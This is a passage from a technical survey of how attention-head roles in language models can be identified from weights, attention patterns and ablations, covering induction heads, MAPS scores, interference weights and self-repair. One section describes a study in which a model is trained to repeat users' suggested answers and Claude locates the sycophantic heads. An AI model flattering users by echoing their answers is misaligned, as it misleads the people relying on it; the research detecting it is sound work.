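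The evidence about what L4H7 writes consists only of subspace overlaps, which discard signs and don't show how the head transforms its input. At least three kinds of OV circuit could fit it. Suppose the head gives its own position a weight of 0.358 and writes nothing about other positions. For a vector $x$ in the subspace that it reads:

- If $W_{OV}$ copies $x$, the stream afterwards contains $1.358x$, and the head has strengthened the information.
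- If $W_{OV}$ reverses $x$, the stream contains $0.642x$, and the head has partly erased it.
- If $W_{OV}$ turns $x$ into a vector $x'$ in new directions, the stream contains $x + 0.358x'$, and later heads can read the information in a second place.

Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that L4H7 relays information to later layers, but they acknowledge that the residual stream carries information forward anyway, so what the head adds is still unclear. The head could also be erasing information. Elhage and colleagues saw some heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, and they think these heads may clear space in the stream. The eigenvalues of L4H7's OV circuit would help show whether it strengthens or erases information, though small leftover components could dominate them if the head moves information to new directions.

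### Telling the jobs apart

The mechanisms described above predict different results on three tests.

| Job of the previous-token head | Its OV circuit combined with an induction head's QK circuit | Tokens its full OV circuit raises most | Where replacing its output should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells an induction head which token came before | Matches tokens with themselves | Possibly nothing meaningful | The induction head's keys |
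| Helps to join word pieces | No match needed | Perhaps words containing the attended piece | The MLP layers that combine the pieces |
| Predicts the next token directly | No match needed | Likely continuations | The logits |
| Passes information to a second head | No match needed | Possibly nothing meaningful | The second head's values |

The first test needs a measure that takes signs into account, such as the eigenvalues of the combined matrix or the share of tokens whose best match is themselves, so a composition score or projection kernel isn't enough.

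If the second test produces a list of likely continuations, that is good evidence that the head predicts them, but a meaningless list may only mean that later components use the head's output. When Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the tokens most closely associated with each head's output subspace, the lists for early heads were hard to interpret.

The third and most direct test, path patching, replaces what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs unchanged. A researcher can test the link to an induction head by running the model on S A B C A and on S D B C A, then feeding the previous-token head's output at B from the second run only to the induction head's keys in the first run. In the toy example, no position would then match the current A, so B's share of the attention would fall from 93% to 20%. Feeding the same output to a later head's values would test V-composition.

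Path patching needs carefully chosen pairs of texts. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares circuits across languages, also uses Ferrando and Voita's method because it doesn't require such pairs, although the method tends to find larger circuits and more generic components. A pair can also hide previous-token heads if the token they move is the same in both texts. When Ferrando and Voita compared sentences like the one about John and Mary with versions that contain three different names, these heads were important in both, so they didn't stand out in the difference.

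We know of no study that applies these tests to many previous-token heads and compares what they write. In the closest work we know of, Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the output subspaces of ten such heads in GPT-2 small. About 91% of the time, a random pair of these heads overlapped more than a random pair from outside the group. Some of this similarity may come from depth, because all ten heads are in layers 2 to 6 and heads in the same early layer tend to overlap more than average. Two heads can also write to the same subspace but have very different OV circuits, for example if one has the matrix $W_{OV}$ and the other has $-W_{OV}$.

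## How well head types can be identified from weights alone

Researchers have mostly used weights to confirm labels they had already assigned by running the model. This shows that weights and behaviour can agree, but not how often researchers could find the right label from weights alone. Two studies come closer to showing that. In one, researchers score every head in six models for a list of operations. In the other, researchers give a language model the weights of small models and ask it which heads do what.

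### Scoring every head for an operation

Elhelo and Geva (2025), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, score heads with a method they call MAPS. It uses only the OV circuit, so a MAPS label describes what a head would write if it attended to a token, not where the head attends. For an operation such as naming a country's capital, the method has four steps:

1. Collect pairs that express the operation, such as (France, Paris), and keep those in which both words are single tokens.
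2. Compute the head's full OV circuit $M$, in most cases with effective embeddings (the first MLP layer's output) instead of raw ones.
3. For each pair, check whether the second word is among the $k$ tokens whose logits rise most when the head attends to the first word.
4. Take the share of pairs that pass.

If $D$ is the set of pairs and $m_s$ is the column of $M$ for the attended token $s$, the score is

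$$\phi(M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\,\big].$$

When the operation is copying, this is the top-$k$ share described earlier. Using $-M$ instead of $M$ finds heads that suppress the answer. For most operations $k$ is 10, and for copying it is 1. The Llama models have a larger vocabulary with more variants of each word, so their $k$ is 25, or 3 for copying.

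Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing an operation if it scores at least 15%. They tested 20 operations, which include copying, giving a word's first letter, naming a country's capital, forming comparatives and translating into Spanish. The six models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

A threshold of 15% is low but far above chance, since a random token would be among the top 10 of 50,000 only 0.02% of the time. The control was random matrices with the same average and spread as each layer's OV circuits. In five of the models, none of these matrices passed the threshold for any operation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 trained heads. A label is therefore good evidence that training shaped the head's weights towards the operation. But a head at the threshold misses the answer for 85% of the pairs, so it may not perform the operation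 reliably.

### Comparing the scores with what heads write

To check the scores, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the last word and counted how often the right answer was among its top tokens, first with every head forced to attend only to the last word, then with the heads attending normally. The forced run tests whether $M$ predicts what the OV circuit does with a real input, while the normal run also depends on whether the head attends to that word at all.

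The table gives the results for some operations in Pythia 12B. The last two columns are correlations, across the model's heads, between the score from the weights and the score from the outputs.

| Operation | Heads scoring 15% or more | Best head's score | Correlation, forced attention | Correlation, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Word to antonym | 15 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
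| Copying a word | 9 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Copying a name | 23 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Word to last letter | 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

With forced attention, the weights predict the outputs well for operations that at least one head performs well. They do worse on homophones and last letters, but hardly any head performs those operations, so there is little variation between heads to predict. Normal attention lowers every correlation in the table, especially for copying. Many heads that would copy a word if they attended to it evidently attend elsewhere on these prompts. The drop was generally smaller in Llama-3.1 8B, where the correlation for names was 0.95 with both forced and normal attention.

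Most heads score close to zero on any one operation, so a few strong heads could account for much of each correlation. The results therefore support using weights to identify the strongest heads more than using them to rank the others.

The scores use only single tokens, but Elhelo and Geva repeated the comparison in three models using words that span several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower.

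### Removing the highest-scoring heads

The researchers also tested whether removing these heads lowers the models' accuracy. For each operation, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt that requires it, such as "The capital of France is". They then compared the model's accuracy with the result of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table includes both clear successes and failures.

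| Model | Operation | Heads removed | Accuracy, intact | Without top-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B | Copying a word | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Copying a word | 150 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

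In Pythia 12B, removing the top-scoring heads cut accuracy by at least 32% of its original value for every operation tested, while removing random heads cut it by at most 13%. Accuracy often fell less in the Llama models. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right pronoun just as often without the 154 heads that scored highest for that task, so other components, perhaps MLP layers or lower-scoring heads, must also be able to do it.

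To check that the damage was specific, the researchers also measured accuracy on other operations as controls. Removing the heads for capitals from Pythia 12B left control accuracy at about 0.90. Removing those for comparatives reduced control accuracy from 0.92 to 0.63, so some of those heads also serve other purposes. The choice of controls somewhat favours the method, because the researchers chose operations that shared few heads with the one they were testing. For four of the ten operations in Pythia 6.9B, no control met their conditions.

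This experiment tests the ranking of heads rather than the 15% label. Only two of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B have the label for copying, but the researchers removed 150. This nearly eliminated copying, while removing random heads did no harm, so many of the heads needed for copying probably fall below the threshold. One reason may be that the model's vocabulary contains variants of the same word. It has at least nine tokens for "hello", including "Hallo", "Bonjour" and "Hola", and a head that raised the scores of several could push the exact word out of its top three.

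MAPS also finds heads that researchers had identified by running models. In GPT-2 small, it labelled all three name-mover heads as name copiers and both heads that lower the logits of names as name suppressors. It found 21 more name copiers, including six that researchers had identified as backups that take over when the main name movers are removed. It missed one backup name mover and one backup suppressor.

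### Successor heads

A successor head maps an item in a sequence to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould and colleagues looked for this operation in every head of several language models.

A successor head is easier to distinguish from other heads by what it writes than by where it attends. In the text "Monday, Tuesday,", it may attend from the second comma to "Tuesday", but so would a previous-token head. The successor head then raises the logit of "Wednesday", whereas a copying head attending to the same token would raise the logit of "Tuesday".

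The eigenvalue copying score would miss this operation. Suppose a head only maps each day of the week to the next, with Sunday leading back to Monday. Applying the map seven times returns every day to itself, so the eigenvalues are the seven seventh roots of 1. They each have an absolute value of 1 and add up to zero, so the score is 0. For a sequence with an end, such as a list of years, every eigenvalue is zero, so the score is undefined.

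MAPS can find successor heads because it checks particular off-diagonal entries. One of its operations maps a year to the following year, such as 1728 to 1729. The best head scored 0.95 in GPT-2 xl, 0.99 in Pythia 6.9B and 1.00 in Pythia 12B. Removing the top-scoring heads reduced accuracy on the task to zero in all three models, while removing random heads changed it by at most 0.05. The Llama models have no score for this operation because their tokenizer represents too few years as single tokens.

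A head can pass this test without being a successor head. The 47 heads that pass in GPT-2 xl only needed to have the following year among the ten tokens they raise most, so a head that raises all nearby years would pass too. Head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia 6.9B, which links names and events to dates, might pass this way. When it attends to "1861", the five tokens it raises most are 1861, 1863, 1860, 1864 and 1870. The next year, 1862, isn't among them but could easily be in the top ten. A stricter test would require the next year to be the token the head raises most.

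The same problem may affect other labels. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads known for copying names also pass the tests for giving the next year, a country's capital and a country's language. They might perform four separate operations, or they might simply promote words closely related to the one they attend to.

### Describing heads without a list of operations

A fixed list can't reveal an operation that nobody thought to include. MAPS therefore has a second procedure, which describes a head from its most prominent effects. It first finds the tokens that the OV circuit amplifies most, using the ratio

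$$\sigma_t = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}\,e_t\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert},$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding. Dividing by the embedding's length stops tokens with long embeddings from dominating the list. For each of the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, the procedure lists the five tokens whose logits the head raises most. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then describes any pattern it sees in the lists or reports that there is none.

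Some of the patterns are easy to recognise. Head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Head 2 in layer 26 of GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship". GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models.

That figure is too high. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and found that, for 80% of them, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of the errors, or about 17% of all heads checked, it had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is typical, more than a quarter of the patterns GPT-4o described aren't there, and the share of heads with a visible pattern is closer to half. GPT-4o rarely missed a real pattern, so the procedure is better for finding candidates than for labeling heads.

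Both MAPS procedures work less well in early layers. GPT-4o described patterns for 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20–60% in the early and last layers. Previous-token heads are hard to find this way because they tend to be in early layers and needn't affect the logits.

### A language model that reads the weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. In one experiment, Astra listed exactly the heads that copy in each of three small language models. The researchers reported no controls for that result and made only two attempts per language model.

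Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He trained three character-level models, one on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Each model had four layers, six heads per layer and about 7 million weights. He removed the embeddings and the unembedding, so Claude could not tell which character was which or compute a full OV circuit. Claude could analyse the weight matrices in Python but was not allowed to run any part of the network on any input.

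To check the answers, Kundu ran the complete models on repeated random characters and measured each head's attention. A head counted as an induction head or a previous-token head if its score was at least 0.3. The table shows the results of five runs per model, where "3.1" means head 1 in layer 3.

| Trained on | Measured induction head | Claude's most common answer | Measured previous-token heads | Claude's most common answer |
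|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 (5 of 5 runs) | 0.3, 2.0 | 0.3 (3 of 5 runs) |
| Romanised Japanese | 3.2 | 3.2 (5 of 5) | 0.2 | 0.2 (5 of 5) |
| English | 3.3 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 (3 of 5) | 0.0 | 0.0 (4 of 5) |

Claude named the measured induction head in all 15 runs, but it often named other heads too. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed heads and wrong ones, was 0.70 out of 1. On the Python model, one of the four heads it named was correct, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

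The hit rate alone is only limited evidence of skill. Someone who knew only that induction heads tend to be in later layers could pick four, one and three heads at random from the last layers of the three models, and would include the right head in all three about 6% of the time. But every head Claude named had a higher measured induction score than every head it didn't name. Random picks of the same sizes would do this about once in 1,800 tries. Claude's mistakes were therefore mostly about where to draw the line between induction heads and other heads, rather than which heads scored higher.

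Claude's method was much like the one human researchers developed, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. In every run, Claude multiplied query, key, value and output weights together, compared composition scores with those of random matrices, and looked for K-composition between earlier and later heads.

Claude did somewhat better on previous-token heads, with an average F1 of 0.78, but it never found head 2.0, the strongest one in the Python model, with a score of 0.66. It had concluded that previous-token heads must be in layer 0. Even in layer 0, the missing position embeddings made the task harder. Claude treated heads that attend a fixed distance back as rotations of the position vectors, but without the embeddings it couldn't tell what angle corresponds to one position. For the Python model, it had to guess which head attended exactly one position back.

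The result is more credible because Kundu fixed the grading rules before the first run, and an audit of all 15 transcripts found that Claude never ran the network. Elsewhere in the study, Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks it saw, but none of those was a language model. The head-finding test included no untrained network, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have named induction heads in a model that had none.

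Another question in the same test shows why such a control matters. Claude also had to say what kind of text each model was trained on, and it answered "English" all 15 times, even though its own analysis had found that the Python model used many more distinct characters than the other two.

The sample is also small. Repeated runs on the same model tended to give similar answers, so the evidence is closer to three cases than to 15. Kundu measured only attention, so the test shows that weights can predict an induction-like pattern, but not whether the heads raise the logits of the characters they attend to.

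### Different heads for the same behaviour

In another case from Kundu's study, weights and attention patterns pointed to different heads. He trained three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model with 72 heads. Each prompt contained a question and an answer the user tentatively suggested. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to repeat the user's answer. Claude had to identify the sycophantic model and find where in the network the two differed.

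In half of the runs, Claude had only the weights, this time including the embeddings and the vocabulary. It computed how strongly each head's OV circuit copies answer labels such as "A" and "B" compared with random tokens. In one model of each pair, late heads copied labels much more strongly, and Claude identified that model as the sycophant. In the other runs, it could also see attention patterns on prompts it wrote, and it looked for heads that attended to the suggested answer.

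| Pair | Head named from the weights | Head named from attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 12.1 |

Each approach picked the right model in all six of its runs. The two runs on each pair named the same head, so each approach effectively had three successes out of three, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. GPT-6 Astra had failed at the weights-only version in all four of its attempts, but it may not have had the embeddings.

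Kundu tested the named heads on 200 new prompts. To pass, a head had to give the suggestion at least twice as much attention in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and at least 0.10 more. All the heads named from attention passed, but those named from the weights all missed the 0.10 margin, with about 0.08 of their attention on the suggestion in the sycophantic models and 0.01–0.03 in the honest ones.

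This result doesn't show that the weights were misleading, because Claude's claim about the late heads concerned what they write, which a test of attention can't confirm or refute. Both answers could be right if heads in layers 11 and 12 fetch the suggestion and heads in layers 16 and 17 help turn it into an answer. Ablating each group of heads would have tested this, but Kundu didn't ablate the late ones. The task also favoured the OV approach, because the sycophantic model often had to copy a single letter. Sycophancy in open-ended conversation might not leave such a clear trace in the weights.

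### What a head can do and what it does

A weight signature shows what a head could do, which may differ from what it does on a given prompt. Bento gave this warning about a measure of QK weights. For example, head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has a MAPS score of 0.88 for copying names. But when Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the name was the head's top token only 23% of the time. This rose to 92% on a prompt that listed several names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again.

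The weights correctly predicted what the head would write about a name, but not when it would attend to one. A study of the first prompt alone would have underestimated the head's ability to copy names, while a study of the weights alone would have overestimated how often it copies them in that context.

One head can also perform several operations. Elhelo and Geva grouped their operations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the labelled heads had operations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. All the name movers and name suppressors in GPT-2 small also scored for other operations. Some of these extra labels may come from the loose top-10 test, but if even a few are correct, a label like "name mover" describes only part of what the head's weights can do. The weights don't show which of a head's operations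 matter on a given text.

### Large weights that do harm

Weight signatures usually rely on the assumption that large entries are important. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show that this can be wrong. A residual stream with a few hundred dimensions has to carry information about thousands of tokens, so the token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Training that strengthens one connection can therefore create others that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, which Turner and colleagues define as interference weights.

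One study used a model with one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Multiplying its matrices together gives about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. On the direct path $W_U W_E$, the largest connection from the token "IN" is to the logit of "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

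The researchers gave each connection two scores. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful connection has a negative score. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the connection's effects on the logits and $p$ is the model's output probabilities. For a connection that adds $a$ to a single logit, the quantity inside the average is $a^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that token's probability. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million gives an effectiveness of 0.000002. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.026. The second connection is a quarter of the size but about 13,000 times as effective.

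In the trained model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a much better indicator of whether a connection was helpful. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of connections while raising the loss by only 0.01, and the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful. Size is still sometimes informative. One feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest connections to the tokens that begin Chinese characters, and those connections were very helpful.

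The "IN" example doesn't involve an attention head, but OV and QK circuits use the same crowded residual stream, and the study found the same general pattern in them. Interference affects some signatures more than others. If a signature lists the tokens that a head raises most when it attends to one word, any of them could be interference. A MAPS score is safer because a head must give the right capital for at least seven of about 45 countries to pass, and interference is unlikely to produce that many by chance. The procedure that describes heads without a list is more vulnerable, because it selects the tokens that a head amplifies most whether or not the head ever attends to them.

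Separating useful connections from interference requires text. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness from about 537 million tokens, and they say the method doesn't scale well to the largest models.

### One computation in several heads

Methods that score heads one at a time can miss computations that several heads share. Suppose three heads each raise the right answer's logit by 1 and a different wrong token's logit by 1.5. No head has the right answer as its top token, so all three would fail a MAPS test with $k = 1$. Together, they raise the right answer's logit by 3 and each wrong token's logit by only 1.5.

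Turner and colleagues' model contains a similar case, but with paths through the network rather than separate heads. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". The direct path, the attention layer and the MLP layer each favour a different wrong token, but "E" is the only token that all three raise fairly strongly.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids treating heads as the basic units. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

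$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. Training adjusts the pieces so that only a few are needed on any input. The model's output has to stay the same when the others are partly or wholly removed, even if an adversary chooses the most damaging combination. A layer's query matrix contains the weights of all its heads, so a single piece can include parts of several heads.

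In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces into which the attention layers were decomposed typically spanned several heads. Attention to the previous token, one of the behaviours decomposed in this way, used non-overlapping subspaces in the OV circuit. This fits the idea that attention to the previous token can carry several kinds of information.

If larger models work the same way, the question of which head is the previous-token head may sometimes have no good answer. But the evidence so far comes from one small model, and removing single heads can still have large and specific effects. The method also needs text to learn which pieces matter on which inputs, so it doesn't identify anything from weights alone.

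### Expressing QK weights in learned features

A full QK circuit leaves out what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. To include it, Kamath and colleagues describe the stream in terms of learned features instead of tokens. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained on a model's activations, approximates the stream at each position as a sum of feature directions, only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

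Let $f_a(i)$ be the strength of feature $a$ at position $i$, and let $v_a$ be its direction. Leaving out scaling, a bias and the part of the stream that the features fail to capture, the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b.$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. Sorting the terms by size shows why the head attended where it did.

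For the text about Aunt Sally, this supplied the explanation missing from the original graph. The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' input at "Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

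In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, two kinds of match contributed separately. One linked "Mary" to the token that had followed "Mary" earlier, the usual induction mechanism. The other linked features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. A signature based on matching tokens would detect the induction match but could miss the match between name features.

In one example from the same study, the raw weights agreed with the feature analysis. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a banana is a given colour, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the colour was yellow, and others did so if it was red. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive for the first group and negative for the second. Calculating them required neither features nor text. But the researchers had already found these heads by running the model, so the example doesn't show that eigenvalues could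 have picked them out from all the others.

The method explains attention scores one at a time, but softmax makes the attention on each position depend on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to one position because its score for another is low. The researchers expect that a head can play different roles on other texts, and they label each head only by what it does on the prompt under study.

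More importantly, the method relies on data twice. The autoencoder learns the features from activations, and the strengths $f_a(i)$ come from running the model on a particular text. One could keep only the weight terms, $v_a^\top W_{QK} v_b$, but some of these would be interference. Turner and colleagues note that many large connections between pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Multiplying by the feature strengths removes such connections, but the result then depends on the text, as a pattern signature does.

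## Whether either signature predicts the effect of removing a head

A head can attend to the right token and raise its logit without the model needing it, because other heads may do the same job. Pattern and weight signatures can't detect this, since they don't measure how much the model's output depends on the head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the prefix-matching score observational and adds an ablation score. The test text contains three random tokens A B C, then a gap, then A B again. The score is the amount by which C's logit falls when the researchers set a head's output to zero:

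$$\Delta_h = \ell_{\text{intact}}(C) - \ell_{\text{ablated}}(C).$$

A positive score means that the head helped to predict C, but it doesn't show how. A first-layer head whose output many later heads depend on could score as high as an induction head. Ablation is therefore a third criterion for a label and can't replace the other two.

### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Olsson and colleagues describe two ways to remove a head. In a full ablation, they set the head's output to zero and let everything after it change as a result. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they also freeze every attention pattern as it was in the intact model, so the ablation changes only the information later heads move.

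The earlier toy text S A B C A shows why the choice matters. In it, an induction head gives B 93% of its attention with the help of a previous-token head. Suppose the induction head raises each attended token's logit by 5 times its attention weight, and only the induction head's keys read the previous-token head's output.

| Head removed | B's logit after full ablation | B's logit after pattern-preserving ablation |
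|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Previous-token head | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Induction head | 0 | 0 |

When the previous-token head is fully ablated, the induction head has nothing to match, so it spreads its attention evenly over the five positions. Pattern-preserving ablation excludes this change, so the difference between the two results (3.7 here) measures the part of the previous-token head's effect that passes through later attention.

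Either ablation method works for an induction head in the last layer. In a deeper model, removing an induction head can also change where later heads attend. For example, GPT-2 small has a copy-suppressing head whose attention depends on earlier heads' predictions. Pattern-preserving ablation prevents these changes in attention, so it is the cleaner test of whether the induction head itself moves the token towards the output.

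### What Olsson and colleagues found

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers. The main results use pattern-preserving ablation, so they provide little evidence about previous-token heads.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures the effect of removing a head in two ways. The first is the change in the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The second is the dot product of two lists of changes in loss on 10,000 separate tokens. One list contains the changes caused by removing the head. The other contains the changes over the short period early in training when induction heads form, scaled to length 1.

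For example, suppose the loss on one token fell by 3 during this period, while the loss on another rose by 4 because the model wrongly predicted a repeat. The scaled list is (−0.6, 0.8). If removing a head changes the two losses by +1.5 and −2, the dot product is −2.5, so the ablation undoes half of the original change.

In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, so the prefix-matching score was a good guide to which heads mattered. Olsson and colleagues consider the same evidence only suggestive for models with MLP layers, where removing a head can disturb later neurons even if the head had no meaningful role.

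They also list two exceptions, which they don't explain. One is a head in the six-layer attention-only model that isn't an induction head, although removing it has a similar effect to removing one, resembling a reversal of the early change in training. This head develops only in the second half of training. Because the attention patterns were frozen, the head can't work by changing where later heads attend, and the model has no MLP layers, so the head must affect the logits directly or through the values of later heads. It might copy text using a kind of match that doesn't show up on random tokens, but testing this would require examining its OV circuit and its attention on ordinary text.

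The other exception is an induction head in the six-layer model with MLP layers. Removing it changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing other induction heads. This may be due more to how the score is calculated than to what the head does. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.3 and at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.7. The model is worse at both tokens, but the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.6, so it appears to learn more from context. Olsson and colleagues saw such apparent improvements when they removed most heads other than induction heads from the attention-only models.

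*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* tested larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small share of heads, chosen by prefix-matching score, lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, much more than removing the same number of random heads. Keeping the heads but blocking their attention to tokens that followed an earlier match lowered performance at least as much as removing them. Any extra drop may occur because softmax moves the blocked attention to other tokens, and the OV circuit then writes information from those tokens instead.

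### Training models to have more induction heads

If a strong induction pattern showed that a model relied on a head, training that strengthened the pattern should also increase the reliance. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this by adding short copying exercises to the training text. Each exercise contained 20 random tokens, a space, and the same tokens again, either in the same order (forward) or reversed (backward). A third version mixed the two. The chance of inserting an exercise before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

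They trained models with about 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and a natural-only model at each size for comparison. Models of the same size had the same number of training steps and the same sequence length, so they used the same amount of computation. The exercises therefore replaced some natural text, and losing that text could itself affect the results.

The induction score measured prefix matching on a random 500-token sequence repeated once. In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made strong induction patterns appear two or three layers earlier and in slightly more heads. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-only model's scores peaked earlier and higher. Its top head had a positive score in 12 layers, compared with 6 in the model trained on forward exercises. The paper's summary that the exercises reliably increase induction activity therefore fits the smaller models better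 than the largest one.

The backward exercises hardly changed the "anti-induction" score, which is actually a duplicate-token score. A head that copied backwards by attending directly to the token before the earlier occurrence would score zero, so the small change doesn't rule out such heads.

More induction activity did not make the models better at learning from examples. Models trained with and without the exercises scored about the same on standard benchmarks. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, the one trained only on natural text was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

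Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores and compared the damage on these simple tasks with that from removing random heads. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a single number,

$$E(S) = \bar r - t,$$

where $t$ is the task score without the chosen heads $S$ and $\bar r$ is the average score without an equal number of random heads from the same layers. In the table, each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy after removing induction heads, then after removing random heads, with the difference in brackets.

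| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6, +17.0 (39.6) | −14.6, −4.2 (10.4) | −19.5, −4.0 (15.5) |
| Forward exercises | −4.9, +7.3 (12.2) | −10.3, +3.8 (14.1) | −14.5, −2.6 (11.9) |
| Backward exercises | −5.3, +5.3 (10.6) | −8.3, −1.2 (7.1) | −12.9, +0.7 (13.6) |
| Mixed exercises | −19.2, 0.0 (19.2) | −12.5, 0.0 (12.5) | −8.7, −4.0 (4.7) |

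Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in all 12 models, so the pattern score predicts something about the effect of removal. Sabry and Belz also conclude that the natural-only models relied most on their induction heads, because those models lost the most accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker. At 0.5 billion parameters, two of the models trained with exercises show a larger difference from the random control than the natural-only model. At 0.13 billion, much of the natural-only model's lead on this measure comes from a 17% improvement after removing random heads, which Sabry and Belz attribute to noise or a regularising effect.

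The choice of heads also weakens the test. The stated rule was to remove the top 2% of heads in each layer, with at least one head per layer. None of the models has more than 24 heads in a layer, so this always means removing one head per layer, or 4–8% of all heads. In the smallest natural-only model, only 3 of the 12 removed heads had a positive induction score, so the ablation combined the effect of removing induction heads with that of removing many others.

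The experiment still shows that a stronger induction pattern doesn't necessarily mean the model relies more on the heads that show it. In the smallest models, the forward exercises strengthened the pattern, but removing the top-scoring heads did less harm than in the natural-only model. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created several heads that can stand in for one another. Without OV scores, we can't tell whether these heads copied what they attended to.

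### How other heads compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one layer of attention heads was removed, a later layer could appear to take over its function. As a result, a layer's direct effect on the logits was much less correlated with the effect of removing it than one would expect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this compensation by comparing a head's direct logit effect with the change after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for 0.3. If the logit instead fell by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, because later components would have lowered the logit further. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. In the toy model above, the previous-token head has no direct effect, but removing it lowers the logit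 by 3.7. This measure counts the entire drop as breakage, even though the previous-token head's only function is to help the later head.

McDougall and colleagues describe two ways that other heads compensate when they remove the name-mover heads from GPT-2 small. Backup heads attend more to the correct name and copy it, while suppressing heads attend less to the name and so lower its logit less. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like repair can be opposition already present in the intact model. On the John and Mary task, the seven heads that fit its account all oppose the heads under test, and they do so less when those heads contribute less.

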